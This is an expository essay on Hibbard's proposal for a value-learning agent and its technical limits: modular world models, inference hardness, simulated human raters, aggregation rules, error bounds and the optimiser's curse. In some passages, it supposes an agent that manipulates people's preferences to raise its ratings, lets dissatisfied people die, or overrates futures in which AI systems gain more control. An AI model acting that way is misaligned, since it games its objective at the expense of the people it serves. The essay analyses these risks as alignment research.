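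Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World less than a minute of play from each of two games and then up to 3,000 steps to improve its model. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game in which early rewards are very hard to reach, it was the only agent they tested that collected the first key. PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a world model, failed to do so in 20 million steps, and WorldCoder, which writes the world model as a single program, also failed. WorldCoder's model had fewer than 100 lines, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World's, and predicted that the player could fly. On random frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the next observation exactly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. PoE-World also did best at *Pong* among the agents with little training, losing by about 12 points on average. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps and eventually won by 17.

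To make the calculation feasible, PoE-World treats the features of objects as independent of one another, given the history. Suppose a player at the edge of a platform will either keep walking or fall straight down, with equal probability. If the model predicts horizontal and vertical movement separately, it gives a 25% chance that the player moves forward while falling and a 25% chance that the player hovers in place. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore added learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. The agent collected the key in five of nine attempts with the constraints and two of nine without them. On a rearranged level, it succeeded in four of nine attempts with them and two of nine without. Nine attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. The constraints hardly changed the proportion of observations that the model predicted exactly, so that score can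 miss errors that matter to a planner.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues believe that writing one large program is intractable even for Atari games. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did write one, using a language model and informative moments selected from recorded play. They held each action for eight frames and checked whether the model predicted the player's exact final position. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their program was right for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, while PoE-World was right for 0.3%. The test is severe because a model with a 90% chance of being right on each frame would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

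The comparison was also uneven. Dong and colleagues gave their language model a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout, including wall positions. They ran PoE-World without its own planner, which didn't finish within their time limit. In another game, *Alien*, PoE-World predicted random play better. It is therefore unclear whether many small programs work better than one large one. The answer probably depends on how much the designers already know about the environment.

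Both systems also depend on software that first turns the screen into a list of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt theirs by hand for each game, so they tested only two. Another system, in *One Life to Learn* (2025), learns probabilistic rules from a single episode in a hostile, random world, with no goal or reward to guide it. For example, its model can give a probability for each place a zombie might move next. Because the rules are readable code, people can inspect and correct them, and perhaps eventually prove things about them.

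### A cut in the wrong place

The harm from a missing link depends on the decision. Suppose a chemical plant has two safeguards, an automatic valve and a cooling pump, and an accident happens only if both fail. Each fails in 1% of emergencies. An agent that models them as separate modules multiplies these rates and gets a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

But both safeguards use the same power supply, which fails in 0.5% of emergencies and takes both of them with it. When the power is on, each fails independently with a probability of about 0.5%, which brings its overall rate to 1%. The true chance that both fail is then

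$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.005025^2 \approx 0.005025$$

or about 1 in 200. The agent's estimate is too low by a factor of 50.

Suppose that running the plant through an emergency instead of shutting it down saves 20, and an accident costs 10,000. The agent estimates an expected loss of 1 from accidents, so it keeps the plant running for an estimated net gain of 19. The true expected loss from accidents is about 50, which makes the net loss about 30, so the agent should shut the plant down.

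Testing the modules separately won't reveal the mistake, because the agent is right that each safeguard fails 1% of the time. Running more simulations won't help either. In a million simulated emergencies, the model produces about 100 joint failures, while the real plant would have about 5,000. Observing both safeguards together in 1,000 real emergencies would almost certainly reveal at least one joint failure, but nobody wants that many emergencies to happen.

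The mistake also looks small by Boyen and Koller's measure, relative entropy. The relative entropy between the correct probabilities and the agent's is about 0.018, close to the average error of the middle grouping in their traffic experiment. Relative entropy weights each state by its probability, so a fiftyfold error about a rare event adds little to it. A modular model can therefore track a system well on average and still be badly wrong about the one combination of events that determines what the agent should do.

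Adding one variable to the model fixes this. If the model includes the power supply and both safeguards depend on it, the safeguards are independent once the state of the power is known, and five probabilities describe the whole system correctly. But a person or the learning algorithm first has to discover the shared cause.

### The hardness of approximate inference

Once every link is in place, the agent still has to calculate with the model. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (1992) reports their result and says that even crude approximations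 can be intractable.

For example, suppose a host has to decide which of 50 people to invite to a party, subject to rules such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "leave out at least one of Carl, Dana and Eve". Finding a list that satisfies every rule can be extremely hard. A network can represent this problem with a variable for each person, set by a coin toss, that determines whether they are invited, and one further variable that is true if the list satisfies all the rules. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero only if an acceptable list exists. Anyone who could always estimate that probability to within a factor of two, or even a million, could therefore tell whether such a list exists.

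Plain sampling can still estimate that probability to within 0.01, by Hoeffding's bound, because an answer of 0 is accurate enough when the true figure is tiny. Sampling no longer works once the agent must account for an observation. Suppose at least one acceptable list exists. The agent learns that the list satisfied every rule and wants the probability that Ann was on it. An estimate that is always off by less than 0.5 would be enough to solve the puzzle. If the estimate is above 0.5, some acceptable list includes Ann, so the host can invite her. Otherwise, some acceptable list leaves her out. The host fixes that choice, asks the same question about Bob, and has a complete list after 50 questions.

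Hibbard's utility function uses probabilities of this second kind, because it weights each internal state history by its probability given what the agent has observed. His claim that computation can approximate human values as closely as one likes may be true with unlimited time. But unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no algorithm can produce even a rough approximation in reasonable time for every model his agent might learn.

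The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out fast, accurate methods for particular kinds of model, such as those with few links or enough randomness for errors to fade. Boyen and Koller's traffic and water models were both tractable in practice. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* makes the same point about the worst case, and proposes analyzing a sampling algorithm's running time to find the parts of a network that slow it down most, then rewriting only those parts.

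## Estimating human values from modelled people

Sampling, tree search and modules all help an agent predict futures, but it still has to score them. Hibbard wants the scores to come from people, but he doubts that people can write their values down as rules. In experiments he describes, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which they preferred, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. In automatic translation, programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules, so Hibbard proposes to learn values statistically too.

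This creates a circular problem, because learning human values takes powerful AI, and powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned them. Hibbard proposes building two agents to solve this. The first watches people and learns a world model but takes no actions. It learns from conversations supplied by many simpler agents, each of which talks with only one person. The second agent uses the finished model to choose actions.

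### Rating a possible future

The finished model contains model people, each of which predicts what a particular real person would say and do. To score a possible future, the agent presents it to each model person and asks for a number from 0 to 1.

Hibbard has a model person from the present rate each possible future. The agent runs one copy of the model forward to that future and keeps a second copy at the present. It turns the first copy's predictions into sights and sounds, which the present-day model person explores interactively before giving a rating. Hibbard first considered asking the model person who lives in that future to rate their own recent experience, but an agent that maximised those ratings could succeed by altering people until they liked everything. Because the ratings come from people's present standards, the agent gains nothing by changing those standards later.

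The model is random, so the same model person may respond differently each time the agent runs the interview. Hibbard averages over the possible interviews:

$$u_d(z') = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'')\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'')}$$

Here *d* is the person, *z′* is the future, *z″* is one way the interview could go, *P*(*z″*) is its probability in the model, and *w*(*z″*) is the final rating. The denominator corrects for interviews that run out of time before the person answers. Suppose the modelled Ann rates a future 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise doesn't answer. Her average rating is (0.48 + 0.15)/0.9 = 0.70.

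The agent then averages over *D*, the set of people it serves:

$$u(z') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(z')$$

Finally, it averages this over all the internal state histories that fit the observed future, using the sum from the first section. The calculation therefore covers every history, person and interview.

This calculation consists of averages inside averages, so random sampling suits it well. The agent can draw one internal history, one person and one interview at random, record the rating, and repeat. If an interview ends without a rating, the agent should repeat the interview with the same person, because drawing someone else would give less weight to people who often fail to answer. Since ratings lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound gives the number of draws the agent needs.

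Hibbard adds rules for difficult cases. Parents or guardians answer for young children. He assigns a rating of 0 to people who have died, because dropping them could give the agent a reason to let dissatisfied people die. *D* contains only people who exist now, so the agent can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please. The agent must also relearn people's values from time to time, since few people today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

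### The modular shortcut

With Hibbard's modular shortcut, the agent can interview each person using only a model of communication with that person, rather than simulating the whole society every time, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Interviewing a thousand people would then take about a thousand times as much computation as interviewing one, and the agent could run the interviews separately.

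The shortcut reduces the computation needed for the interviews, but not for the forecast. Ann is rating a world full of other people, so a larger model still has to predict that world before she can explore it.

A model that contains only Ann also leaves out what she would learn from others before making up her mind. She might rate a new road 0.8 when the agent asks her alone, and 0.4 after a neighbour explains that it would flood his house. People could reasonably disagree about which number better expresses her values, but the model can't produce the second one. A rumour or a persuasive speech might also change thousands of ratings at once, and separate models of each person wouldn't capture that either.

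Linking the models of individuals, as Hibbard allows, would restore these influences but would make the overall model larger. A compromise would be to keep Ann's model small and predict what her neighbours would tell her, as in the influence-based methods of the previous section.

### Three ways to combine ratings

Hibbard acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous justification for adding different people's ratings together. He defends the scale from 0 to 1 as a version of "one person, one vote", because the same limits apply to everyone. But someone whose ratings run from 0 to 1 still has ten times as much influence on the agent's choices as someone whose ratings run from 0.45 to 0.55.

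He considers two alternatives to the plain average. One is to take the minimum, which scores a future by its lowest rating. This idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. The other is to apply a concave function *f*, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, to each person's rating and average the results. Raising a low rating then adds more to the score than raising a high rating by the same amount.

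Suppose an agent is choosing a plan for a garden that Ann, Bob and Carl share, and that *f*(*u*) = *u*(3 − *u*)/2:

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Carl | Average | Minimum | Average of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.715 |
| Lawn and flower beds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | **0.760** |
| Gravel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.625 |

The average favours the tennis court, the minimum favours gravel, and the concave rule favours the lawn.

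Hibbard prefers the concave rule. He thinks helping only the least contented person is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies help other people too. The minimum also gives one person a veto. If Carl rated every plan 0, every plan would score 0 under the minimum and the agent would have no basis for choosing, whereas under the average his ratings would not affect the choice. If a dead person's rating of 0 stays in the calculation, no action can raise the minimum. If the agent drops that rating, it may score higher when the least satisfied person dies.

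Sampling interviews affects the three rules differently. Suppose Carl gives a plan 0.2 in half of his possible interviews and 0.8 in the other half. His average is 0.5, and *f*(0.5) is 0.625. If the agent interviews him once and applies *f* to his answer, it gets 0.28 or 0.88, which average 0.58. Interviewing more people doesn't remove this bias, but interviewing each person several times reduces it.

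The minimum is even more sensitive to noise. If 1,000 people all have a true average of 0.5, and their single answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest answer will typically be about 0.18.

### How many people to ask

Hibbard's average includes everyone in *D*, but the agent could ask a random sample. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, calculated how large the sample must be, as part of a proof that nearly aligned policies exist under certain conditions. Their agent predicts future states of society and asks a random group of assessors to rate them. If it asks *n* people out of *N* and ratings lie between 0 and 1, the sample's average differs from the whole population's by at least ε with probability at most

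$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(1-\frac{n}{N})(1+\frac{1}{m})}\right)$$

where *m* is the smaller of *n* and *N* − *n*. This is Hoeffding's bound with a correction for never asking the same person twice. An agent that asks 1,000 people out of 1,000,000 will be within 0.05 of the true average at least 98.6% of the time. For 95% confidence of the same accuracy, it needs about 740 people from a population of a million and about 425 from a town of a thousand.

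Sampling doesn't reliably find the minimum rating. If one person is worse off than everyone else, a random sample of *n* people out of *N* misses that person with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. For a sample of 1,000 from 1,000,000 people, that probability is 0.999. The agent would have to ask 950,000 people to have a 95% chance of including that person. Missing them matters little if someone in the sample is nearly as badly off. If 5,000 people share the lowest rating, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them less than 1% of the time.

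The rules differ so much because one person in a million can change the average by at most a millionth but can change the minimum by as much as 1. The average is easy to estimate partly because it gives small groups little weight. If a plan ruins the lives of 1,000 people in a million, lowering their ratings from 0.7 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0007, and a survey with a margin of error of 0.05 would not reveal the loss.

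Berdoz and Wattenhofer also cover rules between the average and the minimum, but their bounds for most of these become very weak when the lowest possible rating is close to 0. Hibbard's concave rule avoids this problem because its score is an ordinary average of values *f*(*u*) that each lie between 0 and 1. It therefore needs no larger a sample than the plain average, provided the agent knows each person's average rating accurately enough.

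Even a modest sample would be too much work for real people. An agent that compares five actions, simulates 100 futures for each and asks 740 people about every future needs 370,000 ratings for a single decision, even if it looks only one step ahead. Hibbard gives the same reason for using model people, who can answer as many questions as computing time allows. But the sampling bounds only limit the error that comes from asking some people rather than all of them. If the model people answer differently from the real ones, the resulting error remains even if the agent asks all million of them.

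### How well simulated people match real ones

Nobody has built the world model Hibbard describes. The closest thing researchers can test is a language model that is given information about a real person and imitates that person's answers.

An early result was encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers questioned everyone again two weeks later. In the original analysis, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as often as people's own repeat answers did.

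In a later version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, the figures for the survey's core questions were:

| Method of predicting a person's answer | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Language model with interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

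Predicting the most common answer for everyone already gets a relative score of about 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But the interviews clearly helped, and so did adding answers to other survey questions.

The simulations didn't help predict decisions about real money. In five economic games, those with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites relative accuracies of 0.83 for interview-based simulations on the General Social Survey and 0.66 on economic games. An agent that is supposed to learn what people value would need to predict both what they say and what they choose.

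Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. In 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, they asked new questions of people who had each already answered more than 500, and of simulations of those people. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their simulation's, as a fraction of the scale. The simulations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations with only demographic details, 0.734 for those with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their simulations was only about 0.20.

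These results are much worse than those of Park and colleagues. Some of the difference probably comes from the newer language model, but the questions also differed. Park and colleagues' interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten, even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar situations, such as algorithms that screen job applicants. Their test is closer to what Hibbard's agent needs, because the agent would ask people about futures they have never encountered.

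Predicting populations is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the percentage of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On questions withheld from surveys of a familiar kind, its system had an error of about 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, the system's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

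Hibbard's average is correct as long as the population's average rating of each future is correct. If the model swaps Ann's and Bob's ratings, the score stays the same. The concave rule also depends on how widely ratings spread, and the minimum depends on the lowest rating. Simulated answers tend to be too similar. In the study by Park and colleagues, their standard deviation was 70% of that of real answers when the simulations used demographic details, and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. If real ratings average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, someone 2.5 standard deviations below the average gives a rating of 0.10. With the spread at 70%, that rating becomes 0.25, so the agent would greatly overestimate how well off the worst-off are.

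### Errors that all model people share

Hibbard hopes that averaging over many people will filter out the inconsistencies in individual ratings, but this works only for independent errors. An error that all the modelled people share comes from the model, so asking more of them doesn't reduce it. Peng and colleagues found that the average simulated answer typically differed from the average real answer by 0.352 standard deviations. Asking eight real people gives an error of about the same size (1/√8 ≈ 0.354), so a million simulated people may be less informative than a dozen real ones.

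A large simulated sample also looks more reliable than it is. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes a case where 40% of real people would give a certain answer but 60% of simulated people do. The margin of error is wide enough to include the true figure when there are only a handful of simulated answers, but it is too narrow with 18 or more, and further answers only shrink it around the wrong figure. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers, using earlier questions that real people have answered to find a limit at which the margin of error usually includes the true figure.

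A shared error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, as when all model people rate every future 0.1 too high. The dangerous errors favour some futures over others, and Peng and colleagues found several. The simulations' answers were more favourable to hiring by algorithm than those of the people they imitated, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. An agent that relied on such ratings could overrate futures in which AI systems, including itself, make more decisions. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared models' predictions with the reported life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The predictions leaned towards the values of wealthier countries and were systematically wrong for poorer ones. Averaging the predictions over the world's population would not remove this bias.

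The agent can correct shared errors by asking some real people the same questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a study of how far Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. One language model's estimates were about 75 points from the human results, and a correction based on 500 real answers reduced the gap to under 7 points. With another model, the gap stayed near 30 points however many answers were used.

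Such a correction saves little human effort, though. Wang and colleagues also examined 12 behavioural experiments and found that, after removing the average for each experimental condition, the median correlation between people and their simulations was 0.028. The simulations could show the right average effect without showing which people differed from it. They could not make up for the loss of even a tenth of the original human participants in any of the experiments. The agent could use real answers to check its model people, but it would need answers about futures similar to the ones it is considering, and there will be fewer of those for more unusual futures.

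### Seeing a future and living in it

A person who explores a future for a few minutes may rate it differently from someone who lives there. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people often overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect their feelings. A perfect model of Ann would reproduce her mistaken forecast, so improving the model cannot remove this utility error.

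Hibbard concedes that visualisation is less accurate than experience, but argues that an immersive view can show a great deal about people's health, freedom and happiness, and that people on the whole will give catastrophes low ratings. This is plausible for a famine or a war, but less convincing for gradual changes, because each interview covers only a short period at the end of a history. Although the agent collects ratings at every step, a slow loss of freedom might look acceptable each time.

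Asking people who live in the future would solve this problem but bring back the one Hibbard designed the interview to avoid, since the agent could then benefit from changing those people. He also mentions extracting values from the model without an interview, but says nobody knows how. Given these options, it seems reasonable to trust depicted futures to rule out disasters but put less weight on small differences between ratings.

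### The moral status of modelled people

Suppose a model predicts Ann by reproducing every process in her brain that affects what she says. If those processes give Ann her experiences, the model may have experiences too. A machine might then create, hurt and destroy vast numbers of conscious minds just by predicting people, a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

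Hibbard's design is particularly exposed to this problem. The example above needed 370,000 interviews for one decision, and to learn how people would rate a famine, the agent has to simulate a famine along with its victims. Hibbard argues that the physical brain explains the mind and that technology will create artificial brains with minds like ours. But when he discusses the ethics of modelling people, he considers the privacy and consent of the real people, not the welfare of the models. His utility function averages only over *D*, the people in the outside world, so suffering inside the model wouldn't lower an action's score unless real people's ratings took it into account. He suggests that the members of *D* could agree to admit new kinds of beings, but a model person might exist only for the length of one interview.

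One answer is that no computation can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. If he is right, the agent can run any number of model people without creating a conscious one, but philosophers disagree about whether he is.

It may also be possible to predict people's ratings without copying their minds. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, which are essentially long lists of yes-or-no rules, on demographic details and survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, almost exactly the share that Claude Opus 5.5 matched using interviews and surveys, and hardly anyone thinks a decision tree has experiences. But the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. No such answers exist for a future unlike anything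 people have rated, so the agent may have to predict a person's rating by modelling how they think.

The agent could reduce the risk by interviewing a few hundred model people instead of a million, and by modelling everyone else in the depicted future more crudely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed going further and finding a test that identifies some computations as definitely not people. The test could fail to clear many harmless models, as long as it never cleared one that was a person. Building it would require knowing at least one condition that every conscious computation must meet, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness from which to derive one.

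## How errors in estimates become errors in action

Sampling, modular world models and models of people all make an agent's estimates of its action values slightly wrong. The resulting value loss is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. This loss is limited if the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

### The greedy-policy bound

Suppose every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Whatever state it starts from, its policy is worth less than the best policy by at most

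$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) derives this bound from a slightly weaker result that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987.

The proof uses the state where the agent's loss is largest. In that state, the loss is *L*, the best action is *a*, and the agent takes action *b*. The agent's estimate for *b* is at least as high as its estimate for *a*, and each is off by at most ε, so the true value of *b* is at most 2ε below that of *a*. That would be the whole loss if the agent acted perfectly from then on. But it keeps following its estimates, which adds a loss of at most *L* from the next step, or γ*L* after discounting. So *L* ≤ 2ε + γ*L*, which gives the bound *L* ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

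With γ = 0.99 and a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, the largest possible total is 100. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2.

It can lose that much. Suppose the gardener chooses between two plant foods every evening, and one adds 0.02 more utility than the other. If she underrates the better food by 0.01 and overrates the worse one by 0.01, they look equally good to her, and she may pick the worse one every evening. The discounted total of those losses is 2.

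This guarantee is useful only if the estimates are very accurate. An ε of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the possible range from 0 to 100, and by Hoeffding's bound, estimating a single policy's value that accurately with 95% confidence takes about 184 million samples. With an ε of 0.5, half a percent of the range, the guarantee's bound is 100, which is the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the agent keeps the same options and the same way of choosing, so it doesn't cover self-modification.

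The agent also can't measure ε directly, because it doesn't know the true values. Singh and Yee point out that it can instead check its estimates against one another, much as Guestrin and colleagues' algorithm does. If the estimate for each state is within δ of the value implied by the estimates for the next states, the estimated state values are within δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones. But this check uses the world model's probabilities, so it can't detect errors in the model.

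A small loss may also be a complete failure. Suppose the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.007 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Singh and Yee warn designers to choose rewards and discount factors with this in mind.

### The simulation lemma

To use the bound, we need to know how large ε can get when the world model is wrong. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved that a policy has nearly the same value in a sufficiently accurate model as in the world, a result known as the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) worked out exactly how large the difference in value can be.

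Let *p* be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single step. For example, when the new wall keeps rain off the gardener's flower bed, her model gives the unwatered plant a 0.75 chance of staying firm, but the true chance is 0.5, so the model misplaces 0.25. After one step, the model's predictions and the true probabilities overlap by at least 1 − *p*. Each later step preserves at least 1 − *p* of the remaining overlap, so after *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − *p*)^*t*. With *p* = 0.01, it can fall to 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

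If the agent knows the utilities exactly and they lie between 0 and 1, its error at each step is at most the probability outside the overlap. Adding up the discounted errors gives

$$|V - \hat V| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl[1-(1-p)^t\bigr] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Earlier proofs let the model misplace a fresh share *p* at every step, as if it could misplace the same probability twice. Their bound is γ*p*/(1 − γ)², which can exceed the largest possible total. With γ = 0.99 and a largest total of 100, the two bounds are:

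| Probability misplaced per step | Earlier bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The new bound can't be tightened, because in some cases the error equals it. Suppose a machine earns 1 every day and never breaks down, but a model assigns it a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good. The machine is worth 100, but this small error in the daily prediction lowers the model's estimate to about 50.3, roughly half the true value.

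These figures apply to a fixed policy. An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose up to twice as much, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it picks. With a model that misplaces one part in a thousand per step, the agent could therefore lose up to 18 out of 100. Since the bound is exact, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from changing how models learn.

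When a model predicts positions instead of probabilities, the error may grow exponentially. Suppose each step multiplies any existing error by *L* and adds a new error of at most ε. After *H* steps the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With a new error of 1 mm per step and *L* = 1.1, the prediction could be off by 16 mm after 10 steps and by more than a metre after 50. With *L* = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 mm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar formula and concludes that long simulations are dangerous unless the dynamics shrink errors. Errors in Boyen and Koller's modular beliefs fade for a similar reason.

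### Compounding error in learned world models

These formulas describe the worst case. In experiments, errors sometimes compound quickly and sometimes hardly at all.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that predict what will happen in text-based environments. Such models usually predict one step, then use that prediction to predict the next. The paper's alternative lists the changes from a sequence of actions in one pass, and ordinary code applies them. In a simulated company, a standard step-by-step model's accuracy score fell from 92.5 one step ahead to 70.3 ten steps ahead, while the new model's fell from 93.8 to 81.7. Most of that advantage came from changes other than one-pass prediction, because the average gap was only about 3 points when the models' designs and training were matched.

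They also inserted into both kinds of model the false claim that the company was losing $5,000 a week. The step-by-step model then dropped by 8 to 14 points at every distance, while the new one dropped by an average of 1.7. The damage lasted but didn't grow steadily with distance. They haven't tested whether the better predictions lead to better plans.

Better predictions don't always lead to better actions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) independently reproduced a world model for a simple task in which a point moves between two rooms through a door, and compared three versions whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. More accurate versions reached nearby goals more often. But when the goals were distant, the two most accurate versions ended up farther from them than random actions did. The comparison covers one task with one training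 run per version, so the ranking could be due to chance.

Compounding prediction error probably didn't cause the failures on distant goals. In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), the model's prediction error after 5 steps was 7% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and after 75 steps it was still only 19%. But the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, while the goals were 100 steps away. It scored each plan by how close the plan came to the goal, which can mislead when the route first leads away from the goal to a door.

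In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) separated the effects of model errors from the planner's own limits by giving a simulated robot a perfect model. The planner simulated five steps ahead and chose the actions that came closest to a target. As they moved the target from five steps away to twenty, the success rate fell from 92% to 41%. With a learned model, the success rate at twenty steps was almost the same, at 40%. A network 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the planner's range.

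Average prediction error can also hide an error that changes the agent's decision. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), an agent had to choose whichever of two goals was active, and the researchers added noise to the part of its model that identified the active goal. The agent failed in 43 of 240 episodes and walked into a hazard in 35 of them, but these failures did not show up in the total prediction error. Similarly, an error about the chemical plant's shared power supply changes the decision even though the model is accurate about nearly everything else.

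Several methods slow the compounding of errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports reducing it in two ways, by using 100 separately trained models where an earlier method used five, and by rescaling the signals inside each network. But according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no existing method eliminates the problem.

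### The optimiser's curse

An agent's estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high for the option it chooses. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose the gardener chooses among ten tomato varieties that would all yield 5 kg. Her estimate for each has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If she picks the variety with the highest estimate, she will expect 6.54 kg on average, which is 1.54 kg more than she will get. With 1,000 varieties, she would expect 3.24 kg too much.

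The same thing happens when the options differ in value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That value is at least as high as the true value of the option she picks. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option she picks.

When the varieties are equally good, the gardener is disappointed but loses nothing by her choice. The curse hurts her when she compares options she knows well with options she doesn't. Suppose she could instead grow an old variety that she knows will yield 5.5 kg. In 97.5% of cases, at least one of the ten new varieties will appear to beat it, and each time she chooses a new one she loses half a kilogram.

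An agent that plans ahead takes a maximum at every step, so the overestimates can add up. If it has ten equally good actions at each step and its estimates have a fresh error with a standard deviation of 0.1, it overrates its choice by an average of 0.154 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total overestimate averages 15.4.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the option's true value before seeing the estimate. If the true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², and the errors follow one with variance σ², the corrected estimate for an observed value *x* is

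$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

This correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls it further when the errors are larger. Suppose the varieties' true yields have a mean of 5 kg, and both the yields and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The highest of ten raw estimates then averages 7.18 kg. The correction halves its distance from the mean, which brings the average down to 6.09 kg. This matches the average true yield of the chosen variety.

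If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes what the gardener expects but not what she picks. If some estimates are less reliable than others, it can also change her choice. Suppose one variety has an estimate of 8 kg with an error of 3 kg, and another has an estimate of 6.5 kg with an error of 0.5 kg. The corrected estimates are 5.3 kg and 6.2 kg, so she should plant the second.

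The correction works only if the agent has a suitable prior and knows how large its errors are. If the gardener believes that tomato plants yield 8 kg on average when they really yield 5, her corrected estimates will still be too high. The formula above also assumes independent errors, so it would not remove an error that many estimates share. An agent could learn a prior from earlier decisions, but this is unreliable for plans unlike any it has tried, and a powerful search will find many of those.

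### More samples and more search

When the errors come from sampling, a simpler remedy is for the agent to choose an action using one batch of simulations and estimate its value using a fresh batch. The second estimate is unbiased because it doesn't depend on the sampling errors that influenced the choice. The agent can also run more simulations for every option, which shrinks the errors and therefore the overestimate.

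Neither remedy helps with model error, because a fresh batch of samples from the same model will overrate the same plans. When the agent uses extra compute to consider more plans, it is more likely to find one that the model badly overrates.

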